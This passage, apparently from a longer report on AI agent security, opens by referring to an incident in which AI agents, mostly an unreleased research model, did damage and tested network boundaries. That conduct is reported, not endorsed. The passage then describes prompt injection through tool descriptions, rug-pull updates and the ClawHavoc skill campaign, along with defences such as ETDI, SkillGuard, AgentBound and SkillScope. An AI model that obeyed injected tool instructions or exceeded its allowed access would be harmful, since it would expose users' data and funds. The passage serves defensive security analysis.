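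These results are a good reason not to use the incident to predict how often the office assistant will attack someone, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a network boundary will hold when an agent does test it. Safeguards on the model make an attempt less likely, but they don't repair a flaw in a shared service. OpenAI sells one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage. The Cowork flaw was in a deployed product, and exploiting it took only a malicious file and an address that the product had good reason to approve.

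Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the European Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers about their incidents, and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The EU's AI Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk.

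Network limits matter more for vetted security professionals because their models run with fewer safeguards by design. Anthropic's Red Team Access already requires such limits.

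## Tools supplied by third parties

The office assistant's mail service checks recipients because the developer wrote it to. If the owner finds a ready-made tool online for chasing late payments, a stranger has decided what it sends to the model and what its code does.

Third-party tools come in several forms. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through MCP, either on the user's computer or over the internet. A plugin adds functions to one particular application. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent first reads a skill's short description and, if the skill suits the request, reads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for.

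The first danger is prompt injection through a tool's description, which the model reads as text. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server for telling the time. Its description also contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers whenever the model used a separate wallet tool.

The second is the code. An MCP server on the user's computer usually runs with the same access as the agent that started it. In another example, a server for Google Maps built a hidden web address from number codes and contacted it instead of Google's.

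A tool's description and code can also change after the user has approved the tool, which security researchers call a rug pull. One weather tool in the same study rewrote its description after its third use to include an instruction for the agent to look for API keys.

A user therefore needs to know who published a tool, what the publisher says it does, and what it actually does. Researchers have built different checks for each.

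### Signed definitions

Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that works as follows:

1. The publisher writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, inputs, version and required permissions, and signs it with a private key.
2. The user's application checks the signature against the publisher's public key. It can hide or block a tool that fails.
3. When the user approves the tool, the application stores the version number and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the definition.
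4. If the version or the hash later changes, the application asks for approval again.

Checking a tool's signature stops an impostor who copies the name and description of a trusted document scanner, because the impostor doesn't have the publisher's key. But a criminal can sign a harmful tool under their own name, so a valid signature is no evidence that the publisher is honest.

ETDI also detects only changes that show up in the definition. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading financial documents. They propose that the definition include a fingerprint of the tool's interface, the formal description of the requests it accepts. However, a publisher can change the tool's code without changing its interface, and the wallpaper tool would then pass. Bhatt and colleagues published working code but no test results. Their design also relies on users to read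 each new approval request, and the evidence on approval fatigue gives little reason to expect that they will.

### Permissions declared in advance

Android apps list the permissions they need in a file called a manifest. Two systems apply this idea to agents.

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call against the skill's manifest. For a shell command, a model first reads the command and any scripts it uses to determine which permissions they need. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step would have sent the document to an outside server, but SkillGuard blocked it because the manifest didn't include permission to send data to the web.

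The researchers tested SkillGuard on three coding agents, using 50 skills, each with a disguised and an obvious malicious instruction. SkillGuard reduced the number of successful disguised attacks from 53 to 31 in 150 runs, and successful obvious attacks from 55 to 27. It also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agents completed from 108 to 100 out of 124, with the entire drop coming from one agent, Codex.

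These results could understate the protection, because the test automatically approved every request for a declared permission. But they could also overstate it, because the researchers wrote the manifests from the safe versions of the skills. An attacker who publishes a new skill would write its manifest and could declare every permission the attack needs.

SkillGuard also missed attacks that used permissions the skill legitimately had. A skill for sending email could forward the whole inbox to a stranger, because forwarding needs the same permissions as sending.

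AgentBound, the system built by Bühler and colleagues, puts each MCP server in a container. The manifest lists the general kinds of access a server needs, such as reading files, and the user chooses the specific folder or web address. The container blocks everything else. On a public set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped all the attacks on six, some on one, and none on three. It blocked the altered Google Maps server but not the time server, whose harmful instruction worked through a different tool. The container added a few tenths of a second at start-up and less than a millisecond to each operation.

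Bühler and colleagues had a language model draft these manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of the drafts to the servers' developers. Of the 21 developers who gave a verdict, 17 accepted the draft as correct. Most of the developers contacted never replied, so maintaining manifests may be harder than creating them.

### Replaying a task without the suspect action

A manifest can accurately list a tool's permissions even when they exceed what the user's request requires. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a skill that tracks periods of concentrated work, but also sends its report to an outside recipient on Telegram and collects the user's command history. Neither action is necessary when a user asks to see a week's chart.

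SkillScope maps the actions in a skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious ones, and writes user requests that would trigger them. It then runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once with the suspect action removed. A language model judges the results. For a request $p$, an action $a$ is over-privileged if

$$\neg\,\mathrm{Auth}_p(a) \;\lor\; \mathrm{Unnec}(a,p)$$

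The first term means that the request didn't authorise the action, and the second means that the task still succeeds without it. The same action can therefore be acceptable for one request and excessive for another.

In a test on 200 hand-labelled skills, SkillScope caught 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100. It can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action runs only when the user's request calls for it. This cut excessive actions by about 89%, and every test task still worked.

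| Method | Who published it? | What does it claim? | What does it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETDI | Checks the signature | Detects changes to the definition | Not checked |
| SkillGuard | Not checked | Requires a manifest | Blocks undeclared actions during use |
| AgentBound | Not checked | Requires a manifest | Confines the server to its declared access |
| SkillScope | Not checked | Compares actions with the stated purpose | Observes test runs |

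### What surveys of public collections found

Public collections are too large for anyone to read through. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted more than 20,000 servers in one MCP registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the main skill marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in three months of 2026.

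The surveys measured different things, so their percentages aren't estimates of the same problem. *ASTELD* (2026) reports the figures from an audit of ClawHub by the security firm Koi Security.

| Collection | Number examined | Finding | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub, early 2026 (*ASTELD*) | 2,857 skills | 341 malicious (12%) | Security firm's audit |
| Public skill marketplaces, 2026 (Wu and colleagues) | 68,312 skills | 6,590 over-privileged (10%) | Replayed tasks |
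| ClawHub, June 2026 (Xiong and Zhang) | 61,990 skills | 24,148 flagged by at least one scanner (39%) | Three automatic scanners |
| MCP servers, 2025 (Bühler and colleagues, citing earlier work) | 1,899 servers | About 7% with security flaws | Conventional flaw detector |

Over-privileged skills are not necessarily malicious, since a careless developer can produce one. The researchers checked 300 of the 6,590 flagged skills behind the 10% figure by hand and estimated that 94% of the flags were right. SkillScope wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless skills in their test, but those skills were probably harder to judge than typical ones, because the same error rate everywhere would make more than half of the 6,590 flags false alarms.

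The 39% figure is a much worse guide to danger. Only 446 skills were flagged by all three scanners. One scanner, which uses a language model, labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious.

Xiong and Zhang had two people label 180 skills by whether they needed human review, a broader category than malicious skills. The labelers did not see the scanners' results. The language-model scanner flagged 61% of the skills that needed review, VirusTotal (a service that combines many antivirus programs) flagged 25%, and a scanner that looks for suspicious code patterns flagged 22%. About a quarter of the skills that no scanner flagged still needed review. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files had not changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

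Scanners built for code are poorly suited to checking third-party skills, because many skills contain only instructions in ordinary language. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) collected 48,682 ClawHub skills and found that 56% contained no executable code.

Users often have no feedback from others to judge a tool by, since 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. People also find it hard to judge tools for themselves. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) describes user studies in which participants widely struggled to identify malicious MCP servers.

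### The attack on ClawHub

Koi Security disclosed its findings on 1 February 2026 and named the campaign ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts. The attackers gave the skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. Some skills showed fake error messages that persuaded users to paste in a command, which installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

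Many of the malicious skills targeted the agent as well as its user. *SoK*, a 2026 review of agent skills, reports that 91% of the malicious skills contained prompt injections.

The attack took little effort because anyone with a week-old account could publish a skill, and nothing distinguished the 12 accounts from honest newcomers. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that by late June ClawHub showed results from VirusTotal, a scanner called SkillSpector, and five checks by a language model. One of those five checks looks at how a skill installs itself, and 68% of the software-engineering skills passed it without comment.

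These checks examine the skill but don't establish who published it. Over the same months, skills also became harder for outsiders to scrutinize, because the public archive of skill files went offline and ClawHub stopped displaying the text of users' comments.

### Vetting before listing and limits at run time

Vetting protects every user at once and can catch fraud aimed at people, such as ClawHavoc's fake error messages. If a user pastes a command from one of these messages into their own terminal, it runs outside the agent, where neither SkillGuard nor AgentBound can block it. The advantage of run-time limits, such as sandboxes, is that they don't depend on anyone recognising the tool as malicious.

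A tool that changes after review is a harder test for both. Suppose the owner installs a skill for chasing payments that does only what it claims when the marketplace reviews it. A month later, a thief takes over the publisher's account and releases an update that also uploads the payroll file.

The original review covered a different version, so the marketplace would have to review every update before releasing it. SkillScope could do part of this, since it uses fewer than 50,000 tokens on average to analyse and repair a skill. A signature doesn't prove the update is safe, because the thief may have the publisher's signing key. ETDI would at least prompt the owner to approve the new version.

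SkillGuard would block the upload if the old manifest still applied. But in a similar experiment, its researchers added attacks to safe skills without changing the manifests, and many of the attacks still succeeded. If the update can replace the manifest, the thief can add permission to send data. The assistant should therefore keep using the approved version until the owner accepts any new permissions. Asking her whether the skill may send files to an outside address is also much better than asking whether to install version 1.1.

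A subtler update could replace the company's bank account number in every payment reminder. This needs no new permission, so run-time limits would probably miss it. A reviewer comparing the two versions might notice the change, but it is safest for the assistant to take the bank details from the owner's records and never from the skill.

Remote MCP servers are the hardest to check. The publisher can change the code on its own machine without altering the tool definition, and a container on the owner's computer doesn't confine code running on the publisher's machine. The assistant can still limit what it sends to the server, just as it should limit what it discloses on phone calls.

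For this kind of attack, I would rely more on run-time limits than on the original review, because the limits still apply after an update. The marketplace should also vet new skills and updates, since some attacks never go through the agent's tools.

### What MCP's authorisation rules cover

MCP has its own authorisation standard, most recently updated on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases it on OAuth 2.1, a common way for people to give an application access to an online account without sharing their password. If the assistant connects to an accounting service, the exchange works roughly like this:

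1. The assistant contacts the service's MCP server, which refuses the request and says where to get authorisation.
2. The assistant opens a browser page, where the owner signs in and approves the access.
3. The assistant receives an access token and sends it with every later request.
4. The server checks that the token is valid and was issued for that server.

The last check matters when an agent uses several services. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass them on, so a token for the accounting service shouldn't work at the bank. The July version also tightened some checks. For example, an application must now verify which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response identifies that server, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project.

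Under the standard, an application should request only the scopes it needs and ask for more when a server refuses a request. It should include the scopes it requested earlier so that it doesn't lose them, which means access can grow over a long session unless the application starts again with a smaller set. The scopes are also coarse, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so the application still has to check details such as the recipient.

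Authorisation is optional, and many servers don't use it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth credentials. The authorisation rules also apply only to connections over HTTP, the web's usual protocol. A server that runs on the user's computer and communicates directly with the agent should get its credentials from its local environment. The standard doesn't isolate it from the user's files.

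Even full compliance mainly protects a service from unauthorized callers. It doesn't protect the owner from a malicious server, which can follow every step correctly and then misuse whatever the assistant sends. The application has to decide which servers to trust, what data each one receives, and when to ask the owner before a call.
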